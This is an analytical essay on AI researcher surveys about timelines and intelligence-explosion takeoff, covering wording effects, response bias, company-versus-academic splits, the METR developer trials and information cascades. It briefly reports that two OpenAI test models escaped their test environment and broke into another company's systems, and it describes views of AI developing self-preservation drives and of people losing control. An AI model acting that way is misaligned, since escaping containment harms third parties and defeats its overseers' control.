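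Estimates of very small or unfamiliar risks can change even more depending on how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace answers critics of the surveys and mentions that a different prompt lowered one group's estimates of extinction risk almost a millionfold in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. AI Impacts doubts that the effect would be so large elsewhere. Still, a difference between two groups' estimates means little unless both groups answered the same question in the same form.

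Comparisons over time have the same problem. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The year's security incidents may well have changed people's minds, but the rise in support for slowing down could be smaller than it looks, because the two surveys asked different questions and may have reached different people.

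### Where researchers studied

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those who had taken it in North America. "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", the paper on the 2016 survey, gives forecasts of 30 years for the Asian group and 74 years for the North American group. That 44-year gap is large even compared with the effects of question wording.

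Three surveys found the same result, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample, but its cause is less clear. People who studied in Asia may work on different topics, be younger, or have grown up somewhere with more enthusiasm for technology. The comparison also reveals little about researchers' present surroundings, because someone with a degree from Beijing may have spent the past fifteen years in California.

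The regional difference is in timelines, not takeoff speed, but it affects the overall results. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, so a more representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates. Women were about 66% as likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited.

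### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and that carefully analyzing particular risks would be more useful than collecting guesses.

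Other critics noted that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations linked to effective altruism. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the survey but regretted it, because its questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

Grace replied that people want to know whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask them. The results also address part of Dietterich's complaint. One question about extinction or permanent disempowerment referred only to "future AI advances", without the assumption that human-level AI would arrive. Its median answer in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the question that included the assumption.

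His objection is stronger when applied to takeoff. All the AI Impacts questions about an intelligence explosion concern what happens after machines can do everything people can, so the answers can't show how many researchers doubt that machines will ever reach that point. A journalist who reports a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years, without mentioning the condition, misreports the survey.

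### Who declines to answer

Dietterich's refusal raises a separate problem, because the survey will overstate concern if sceptics decline and worried people reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people left at the questions about extinction. In 2022 AI Impacts had also tried different logos on its invitations, including those of Oxford and MIRI, with no clear effect on the response rate.

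Survey respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. This is the survey's best evidence against selection bias, and it makes it very unlikely that people strongly worried about AI produced the result. It is weaker evidence that sceptics were not underrepresented, because someone who has thought hard about AI risk and considers it nonsense might be especially likely to decline the survey.

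A short calculation shows how many such sceptics it would take to change the result. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 42% put it lower. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the people who didn't reply stayed away because they considered the risk negligible, and that the others resembled the respondents. Out of every 100 people invited, 15 replied and 85 didn't, so the number whose answer would be below 5% is

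$$0.42\,(100-85f)+85f=42+49.3f.$$

The median falls below 5% when this number exceeds 50, which requires $f$ to be above about 0.16, so roughly one non-respondent in six would have to be a sceptic who stayed away on purpose. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people to explain why they were declining, and two of the 12 who explained mentioned opposition to the survey's likely effects among their reasons. That is also one in six, but 12 people are far too few to estimate the share among roughly 17,000. AI Impacts thinks that even one in ten is probably too high, in which case the median would still be 5%.

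Researchers can also decline surveys for mundane reasons. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the replies came disproportionately from junior people. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of how likely extremely bad outcomes are, so such an imbalance may not have mattered much.

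The way a survey recruits people can distort its results far more than refusals to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026) reported that when the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience about extinction beforehand, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% when AI researchers were asked almost the same question in 2023. The slight change in wording and the gap of more than two years may account for some of the difference, but the main reason was probably that people who go to a public event on AI risk already take it seriously.

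Interviews arranged through personal contacts have the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the films, acknowledged that it had approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. Readers can learn from such interviews how well-placed people reason, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

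### What researchers say when nobody suggests an answer

University College London (UCL) ran an even larger survey in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, wanted to know whether a few powerful voices in the public debate represented researchers in general. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the 4,260 participants thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

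The UCL researchers also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam explains that she read and sorted most of these by hand. About 3% of respondents named existential risk, fewer than mentioned malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

These figures are compatible with AI Impacts' results. A person can give human extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns similarly. In the 2024 round, 83% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

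The ranking of the UCL answers also depends on how finely Karanam divided them. She counted existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. If no answer was counted in two of these categories, they add up to 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use. That is still a small minority, but it would rank near the top of the list instead of in the middle.

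Very few respondents brought up takeoff or its opposite. About 1.6% were most worried about the speed of development, and 1.0% were most worried that progress would slow or stop. This suggests that the takeoff debate mattered little to most working researchers in 2024. Respondents weren't asked which side they favored, so their answers don't show how they would have divided.

AI Impacts says that only 4% of the people UCL contacted replied, and that the UCL team selected its population in a way outsiders can't check and excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, so it has a reason to notice these flaws, but a 4% response rate still makes it hard to know what the other 96% think.

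### Whether current methods are enough

In 2025 a presidential panel of the AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That is a clear majority for one of the limits discussed earlier, that present methods can't produce certain abilities. But it doesn't imply that progress will stop, because the respondents could have expected new methods soon. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Someone who took it to mean larger training runs on more text could count a model that reasons at length as a new approach, while someone else could count it as more of the same.

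Severin Field, who later led the interview study of 25 researchers, asked academics, people in industry and AI safety researchers a similar question in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, 111 responded. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Average agreement, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), was 3.57 among safety researchers, 2.40 among academics and 2.29 among people in industry.

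The safety researchers were the only group inclined to think that current methods would be enough. They also disagreed most strongly with the idea that AGI was too far away to worry about, with an average of 1.86, compared with 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for industry.

But apparently only seven safety researchers rated the statements, since all nine of the group's published averages are rounded multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, and 3.57 is 25/7). If their ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as in the whole sample, the average of seven randomly chosen people would have a standard error of about 0.45, and a gap of 1.17 between safety researchers and academics would probably not be due to chance alone. The seven weren't randomly chosen, however. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship with which Field was affiliated, so they may have learned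 about AI from the same teachers and from each other.

### Two camps or a continuous scale?

Field concluded that experts "cluster into two viewpoints". Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that people can always switch it off and that its risks are exaggerated. Others see future AI as an agent that will develop its own drives, such as self-preservation, and be hard to control.

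This conclusion comes partly from the method. Field selected the statements with the strongest correlations and drew a network linking those that correlated at 0.25 or more. At a correlation of 0.25, the answers to one statement account for only about 6% of the variation in the answers to another. In addition, the network groups statements, whereas the conclusion is about groups of people.

Such a network can contain two clusters of statements even if the researchers don't fall into two groups. Suppose researchers are spread evenly along a scale of concern about AI from 0 to 10. Those near 10 agree with alarming statements, those near 0 agree with reassuring ones, and those in the middle are lukewarm about both. The alarming statements will then correlate with one another, and so will the reassuring ones.

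To show two camps, Field would have needed to compare whole sets of answers and find few people in between. The published figures don't strongly suggest such a gap. If half the respondents had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 2, but it was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every statement. Two milder camps, centred on "agree" and "disagree", could still produce standard deviations in this range.

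Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about AI safety research. Many had barely heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field thinks better explanations of these ideas would help. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the correlation alone can't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first.

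A Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts provides better evidence of a split between people. Asked who would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, 46% expected only a few actors and 54% expected dozens of countries and other groups, with few respondents in between. The Council thinks the first group expects scaling to keep working, which would keep frontier AI expensive, and the second expects breakthroughs that would make it cheap. That explanation is plausible, but the survey question doesn't test it, because someone could expect scaling to work and also expect stolen or published models to spread.

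### A chart of software experience

In 2014 Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft software engineer who writes about ethics and the future, made an informal chart for his website, Reducing Suffering. It plots the takeoff views of 23 people, including Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom, Christiano and Naam, against their years of work on commercial software. People with long careers in software mostly expected a slow takeoff, while several of those who expected a hard one had little or no such experience.

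An obvious interpretation is that building large programs teaches people how slowly complicated systems improve. But Tomasik warned against relying on the chart. He had put it together in a few hours from people whose opinions he happened to know, so a different circle of acquaintances would have produced different points. He also guessed some positions. For example, he assumed that Elon Musk expected a hard takeoff because Musk expected human-level AI soon and worried about it. He counted only about 20 of Bill Gates' 33 years at Microsoft, since Gates had spent much of that time running a business.

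Even if every point were exact, age and community could explain the pattern without any effect from software experience. People with 30 years of experience are older. Tomasik noted that the staff of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were mostly in their twenties and thirties and gave a hard takeoff a relatively high probability. The older transhumanist organisations leaned towards a slow one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected that people who work closely with something can fail to see where it is going. He said that the Uber drivers he asked either weren't worried about self-driving cars or didn't know what he was talking about.

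The chart also has clear exceptions. Christiano expected gradual progress although he was still a graduate student, and Gates largely agreed with Bostrom despite having one of the longer careers.

### Divisions that recur

Opinions divide most consistently between people in circles devoted to AGI or AI safety and the wider research field. In 2012–13, respondents from the AGI conferences put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years at 90%, while the most-cited researchers put it at 50%. In Field's survey, safety researchers were the most confident that existing methods could produce AGI. The samples were small and recruited partly through the organisers' own networks, but the surveys found a similar division more than a decade apart, after both the technology and the people had changed. They can't show whether the circles changed their members' minds or attracted people who already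 agreed.

Surveys show much less difference between universities and industry as a whole. Karanam found that about 3% of researchers in each group named existential risk as their greatest worry. In Field's survey, academics and industry staff gave nearly the same answers about whether existing methods are enough. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, both groups' median estimate of extinction risk was at least 5%. But "industry" includes data scientists at banks as well as the people training Claude. In their interviews, Field and colleagues found a clearer gap between academics and researchers at frontier companies.

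AI experts don't always forecast faster progress than other forecasters do, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, two years earlier than AI experts did.

Disagreement within groups is also large compared with most of these differences. When Müller and Bostrom asked about superintelligence within two years, individual answers had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, while the medians of the four groups differed by at most 10. A researcher's group would therefore have been a poor predictor of their answer.

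## AI companies and universities as separate circles

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI taking over AI research and, unlike the broader surveys, treated the leading AI companies as a separate group. They asked how it might happen, whether people discussed it at work and how much it worried them. They also asked about *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year.

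Some participants saw a clear path of incremental improvements from current systems to AI that can do AI research by itself, while others saw major obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs could remove.

| Where participants worked | Number | Typical view |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 7 | Mostly a clear path |
| Formerly at a frontier company | 4 | Mixed |
| Universities | 9 | Widely spread, several seeing major obstacles |
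| Other companies and nonprofits | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

Opinions in universities varied widely. One professor imagined AI searching through the huge number of choices that go into training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. A doctoral student thought current language models couldn't produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. But the same student expected that within one or two years AI would find much more efficient ways to do initial training, which would already be a large step towards automated research.

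The groups also agreed on more than the table suggests. Twenty of the 25 participants considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and at least seven of them were not academics, since only nine participants were.

Researchers who see a clear path do not necessarily expect a hard takeoff. One researcher at a frontier company rejected the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will begin on the day somebody gets it to work. This researcher expected a much more gradual change. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that takes AI "beyond our comprehension". A person could doubt that such a process will happen and still expect research to go ten times as fast.

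The sample is too small, and relies too much on personal contacts, to measure the size of the gap. At most 14% of the people invited took part. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers, paid for the study. Field alone developed the categories and used a language model to help sort the answers into them for the charts. In a group of seven, moving one person to another category changes the result by 14 percentage points.

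### How participants explained the gap

All the frontier-company participants said that their colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI. One praised the company's leaders for raising the dangers themselves and encouraging staff to think about them. A doctoral student, by contrast, doubted that most AI researchers ever considered the problem. Another participant said that academics felt unable to discuss it for fear of losing funding. One interviewee said that anyone who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The professor who saw no obstacle to automating doctoral work said that scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise appear not to know enough.

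If fear of ridicule keeps academics quiet, they will sound more sceptical in public than they are in private. AI Impacts' surveys fit this explanation, since conference authors, many of them academics, took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously.

Company researchers also pointed to their own experience. One participant said that people inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and the objections raised then, which "just turned out to be false". This is a good reason to be wary of new claims that AI has reached a limit. It is weaker evidence for a hard takeoff, because gradual progress would also have proved those objections wrong.

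Some of the gap may exist before anyone starts work. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. If, for example, 30% of new doctoral graduates expected AI research to be automated soon, and they were four times as likely as the others to take a job at a frontier company, believers would make up about 63% of the companies' recruits before seeing any internal evidence. Interviewing the same people before and after they changed jobs would show how much the work persuaded them. The four former company researchers had mixed views, but they can't settle the question because they are so few and chose to leave.

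Money and reputation could push both groups away from the truth. Sceptical participants noted that companies have a reason to exaggerate what AI can do because they have to impress investors. Academics have to impress reviewers, who reward criticism. Knowing these incentives isn't enough to tell which group is closer to being right, because an accurate forecast can please investors too.

The interviews also suggest that the divide is partly between Silicon Valley and other places. A Chinese professor who wrote about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, said that people thought it was impossible or years away. The professor described Chinese companies as focused on applications and making money. Several participants with European perspectives, especially from Germany and Britain, reported similar scepticism. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative.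 They are compatible with the early dates for human-level AI that researchers who studied in Asia gave AI Impacts. People can expect human-level AI early without expecting an explosion, and many of those researchers may now work elsewhere.

### What company researchers can see

Company researchers have some important evidence that academics lack. They use unreleased models, see failed experiments that nobody publishes, and know how their employers divide computing power. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve more of the most capable systems for internal use, which would widen this gap. A few doubted that companies could keep their advances secret for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal information and other researchers make the same discoveries.

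Anthropic's recent history supports the claim that insiders know more. An academic who relied on a careful reading of its public report in August would have underestimated how fast the company was moving.

But inside knowledge is mainly about present systems. Nobody has seen what happens after AI takes over all of AI research, so company researchers also have to guess how quickly ideas will get harder to find and how badly a shortage of chips will slow the work. A researcher who knows one project well may know little about the company's overall progress.

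People also interpret the same facts differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says some observers see the growing use of AI in company research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Publishing more internal data would help, but it would settle the disagreement only if the data showed whether AI was beginning to replace human judgement.

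One participant from a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on. This is a suitable test, and Anthropic's comparison of Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers is relevant to it, but that comparison covered AI research, where the company has the most training examples.

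### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Company researchers' impressions of how much AI helps them may also be wrong. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 tasks that 16 experienced open-source developers did in their own projects. The programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

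For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these developers would have estimated about 80 minutes with it but needed 119, about 1.5 times their estimate. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the trial was better evidence that people misjudged AI's effect than that the slowdown was exactly 19%.

The trial does not imply that academics are better judges than company staff. According to a comment Willison quoted from someone involved in the study, expert forecasters also expected AI to help much more than it did, even after METR told them about the developers' experience. The trial also gives no reason to dismiss the insiders' evidence from benchmark scores and records of computing use, which don't depend on how productive anyone feels.

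An error of this size also doesn't fully explain the large gains people report. If the fourfold gain estimated by Anthropic's staff were too high by a factor of 1.5, the actual gain would still be about 2.7-fold. Their error could easily be larger or smaller, though, because the developers in the trial did different work with much older tools.

In August 2025, METR began another experiment to update the result, with more developers and newer AI tools. Developers from the original trial appeared to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, both with wide margins of error. But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part in a study that required them to do some tasks without AI.

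For example, suppose AI saves 50 developers 40% of their time and saves another 50 nothing, for an average saving of 20%. If 40 of the 50 who benefit refuse to take part, the experiment will find an average saving of less than 7%. But refusals alone don't prove that AI makes developers faster, because the 2025 participants believed AI had sped them up when it hadn't.

Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. Technical workers in another METR survey said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable in early 2026, according to VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. These estimates again rely on self-assessment, which failed in the trial.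 METR's November study of Anthropic used several other kinds of evidence, so the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to what AI does for company researchers now.

### A warning from both sides

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues from companies and universities jointly warned about an intelligence explosion. The paper's 22 authors included Hinton, Bengio, senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto. All wrote in a personal capacity.

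They expect that once AI matches experts at AI research, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Some models they cite imply that progress would become ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation, so that a year of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). The paper warns that society might be unable to adapt, that people could lose control of AI, and that whoever led the race could escape the usual checks on power.

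Its authors call an explosion far from certain, according to *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026). They acknowledge that a shortage of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent one. Academics in the interviews raised some of the same obstacles. The two groups may therefore differ less about what could stop an explosion than about how likely those obstacles are to stop it.

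Both groups can also support the same precautions without agreeing on those odds. Almost all of Field and colleagues' interviewees favoured some form of transparency. The joint paper recommends that governments put independent auditors inside the companies and require reports on how much research AI does. Qubit compares the auditors to the inspectors stationed permanently at American nuclear power plants. The paper also recommends ways to slow or shut down dangerous research in data centres, and emergency plans in case that fails.

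Agreement among 22 people who chose to write a paper together doesn't show that companies and universities agree on average. But the author list shows how hard it is to assign people to either companies or universities. Dawn Song is both a professor at Berkeley and Meta's vice president of AI research, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*. Hinton is an academic who used to work at Google. Yann LeCun, often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, took no part in the paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. He remained sceptical of language models during his years as a senior scientist at Meta, so working at a company with powerful models doesn't always change a researcher's mind.

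### The employees' letter

Two months earlier, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 AI company employees had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. This position was more often associated with the companies' critics. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

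The letter says that the effect of automating AI research is hard to predict, but that progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It doesn't predict a hard takeoff or request an immediate pause, so people with very different forecasts could sign it. In comments published with the letter, Shengjia Zhao wrote that the companies were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger wrote only that if AI would be as transformational as electricity, society should introduce it deliberately. Electricity is also Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a technology that took decades to change the economy.

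Employees who signed the letter weren't necessarily defying their employers. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. When CNN asked the companies about pacing development, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Gold also notes that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. That incident could have persuaded people to support the letter without changing their views on how quickly AI would improve.

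The letter is still hard to explain if company researchers talk up AI only to please investors, because the tools requested in it could slow their own products. But the signatories wanted controls on the whole industry, which each company could support while avoiding the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

### Opposite forecasts in one office

Colleagues can make very different forecasts. Ege Erdil, who helped estimate the returns to research in 2024, and Matthew Barnett, who had pointed out the smooth trend on the Penn Treebank, both worked at Epoch AI. In early 2025 they recorded a podcast debate about when AI would be able to do any job that people can do remotely. Erdil thought it would probably take decades, while Barnett expected it much sooner.

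Both men worked at Epoch and could use the same data on chips, training runs and benchmarks. They disagreed mainly about dates and agreed more about takeoff. That spring they jointly argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, with much less coming from automating research. Soon afterwards they left Epoch to help start Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI to learn office work.

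## How a social circle can shape a forecast

Erdil and Barnett shared an office and a set of data and still disagreed, so people in the same circle don't always share an opinion. In many circles, though, they do. Members may have seen the same evidence, joined because they already agreed, deferred to the same people, benefited from holding a particular view, or learned to think about the question in the same terms. Only some of these causes make the shared forecast worse, and the causes leave different patterns in the data.

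### Five sources of agreement

People in an office who have all tried the same unreleased model can be expected to largely agree about it. Shared evidence generally improves forecasts, but it also makes it easy to count one reason many times. Fifty employees who change their minds after the same benchmark result have only one new reason among them, and a misleading result would mislead them all. When shared evidence explains an agreement, outsiders who see that evidence should come to agree too. Something like this happened at METR, whose staff had expected a large acceleration to be difficult until they examined Anthropic's private data.

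People also choose their circles. If a thousand students read the argument for an intelligence explosion and the hundred who find it convincing go to work on AI risk, those hundred will agree without having influenced each other. Joining doesn't make anyone's forecast worse. The harm comes later, because the convinced spend their careers developing further arguments, while most of the other nine hundred move on to other subjects and never write down their objections. A newcomer then finds a large literature on one side and a few blog posts on the other, whichever side is right. Asking people what they believed on the day they joined would reveal this selection, as it would for recruits to AI companies.

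Deference means adopting a trusted person's view without checking the reasons. It is often sensible, because few people can check an economic growth model, a forecast of chip production and an estimate of training costs. A newcomer who copies an expert will usually do better than one who guesses, but the group loses an independent opinion and the newcomer repeats the expert's mistakes. If people are deferring to a leader, their opinions should shift when the leader announces a new view, even if the leader gives no new argument.

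Some circles reward one view with jobs, funding or respect. These rewards may affect only what people say, so that the circle's public forecast is biased while its members privately believe something else. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a 1955 experiment in which Deutsch and Gerard found that people conformed less when they exchanged answers anonymously than when they could see one another. A gap between people's signed and anonymous forecasts would therefore be a sign of pressure. If the rewards have changed what people believe, there may be no such gap, and a better test is whether people's opinions change after they leave the job, without new evidence.

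Shared concepts are the hardest cause to notice, because people who disagree may share them. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, almost every discussion of AI safety its author hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether slowing down could stop an intelligence explosion. He doubts this is the right discussion, because ordinary rapid progress would also make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. His evidence about San Francisco is anecdotal, but he may be right that both sides give recursive self-improvement too much importance.

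A shared concept makes forecasts worse only if it fits the world badly. One can test whether it is affecting forecasts by asking the same question in different terms. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave very different dates for automating every task and automating every occupation, so at least one of those ways of thinking must be misleading people.

### A line of people who follow each other

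Deference is most harmful when people hear one another's conclusions without the reasons. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published models of how this leads to an information cascade, in which each person follows the earlier speakers and ignores their own evidence.

Suppose people take turns saying whether takeoff will be hard or slow. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points to the truth two times in three, and hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Each person counts every earlier answer and their own evidence as one vote each, goes with the majority, and tosses a coin to break a tie.

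The first speaker has only their own evidence, so they are right two times in three. The second repeats the first answer if their own evidence agrees with it and tosses a coin if it doesn't. The chances that the first two speakers are both right or both wrong are therefore

$$\tfrac23\left(\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac59\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac13\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac29.$$

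In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, their answers cancel out, and the next two people are in the same position as the first two. But once a pair agrees, the third person can't outvote them and repeats their answer whatever their own evidence suggests. So does everyone afterwards. The chance that the line settles on the wrong answer is

$$\frac{2/9}{5/9+2/9}=\frac27.$$

A line of a million people is thus wrong about 29% of the time, hardly better than the 33% for one person alone. If just 101 of them had voted privately and at the same time, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in 3,000.

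The people in the line are reasoning sensibly. When the first two speakers agree, their answers favour one side by odds of 5 to 2, and the third person's own evidence can favour the other side by only 2 to 1. But by following the others, the third person hides that evidence from everyone who comes later.

For the same reason, a cascade is fragile. Someone whose evidence is right three times in four has odds of 3 to 1 and should contradict the whole line, however long it is. If a community abandons a confident view after one moderately informative report, its members may never have had much evidence for that view. But strong new evidence would also change many minds at once, so a sudden change doesn't prove there was a cascade.

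Information cascades depend on people hearing answers without the probabilities or reasoning behind them. If each speaker gave both, listeners could work out the evidence and add their own. Close readers of the AI Futures Project can do this because its forecasters publish both, but someone who hears at a party that everyone at the AI companies expects 2027 can't tell what evidence that forecast is based on.

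### What a hundred opinions are worth

Forecasters can also make the same mistake without copying anyone, for instance because they all trust the same benchmark. Let each of *n* forecasters have an error with variance $s^2$, and let any two of their errors have a correlation of $c$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)c\big).$$

If their errors were independent, $m$ forecasters would have an average error with variance $s^2/m$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

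$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}.$$

With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 forecasters | Worth of 100 forecasters | Worth of 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A group is never worth more than $1/c$ independent forecasters, so once a circle has a few dozen members, recruiting more of the same kind adds almost nothing. People from elsewhere add much more. If the 100 forecasters came equally from two equally well-informed circles, with a correlation of 0.3 within each and none between them, they would be worth 6.4 independent forecasters instead of 3.3.

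Nobody knows how correlated the errors in takeoff forecasts are, because nobody can measure the errors until the events have happened. Similar opinions don't establish that the errors are correlated, since forecasters who are all close to the truth will agree even if their small remaining errors are unrelated.

### Experiments on seeing other people's guesses

Researchers can measure the errors by asking questions with known answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, about facts such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for every accurate answer. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's guesses, or nothing.

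When students saw other people's guesses, their own guesses moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth often ended up near the edge of the group's range of guesses, which would mislead an official who assumed it was near the middle of the experts' opinions.

An identity that holds for any set of guesses shows how this can happen. If $\theta$ is the truth, $x_i$ are the $n$ individual guesses and $\bar x$ is their average, then

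$$(\bar x-\theta)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity (variance) of the guesses. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100, which is the average individual squared error of 1,500 minus the diversity of 1,400. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 105, 110 and 115. The average is still 110, so the group's error is unchanged, but the average individual squared error has fallen to about 117. Every member has good reason to feel more confident, yet the truth now lies outside the range of their guesses.

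Six years later, *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found in a larger experiment that social influence could improve a group's estimate. According to Becker's dissertation, the researchers recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them into networks of 40. The participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar, then revised their answers twice after seeing the average of their neighbours' guesses. In half the networks everyone had the same number of neighbours, while in the other half one person at the centre had far more than anyone else.

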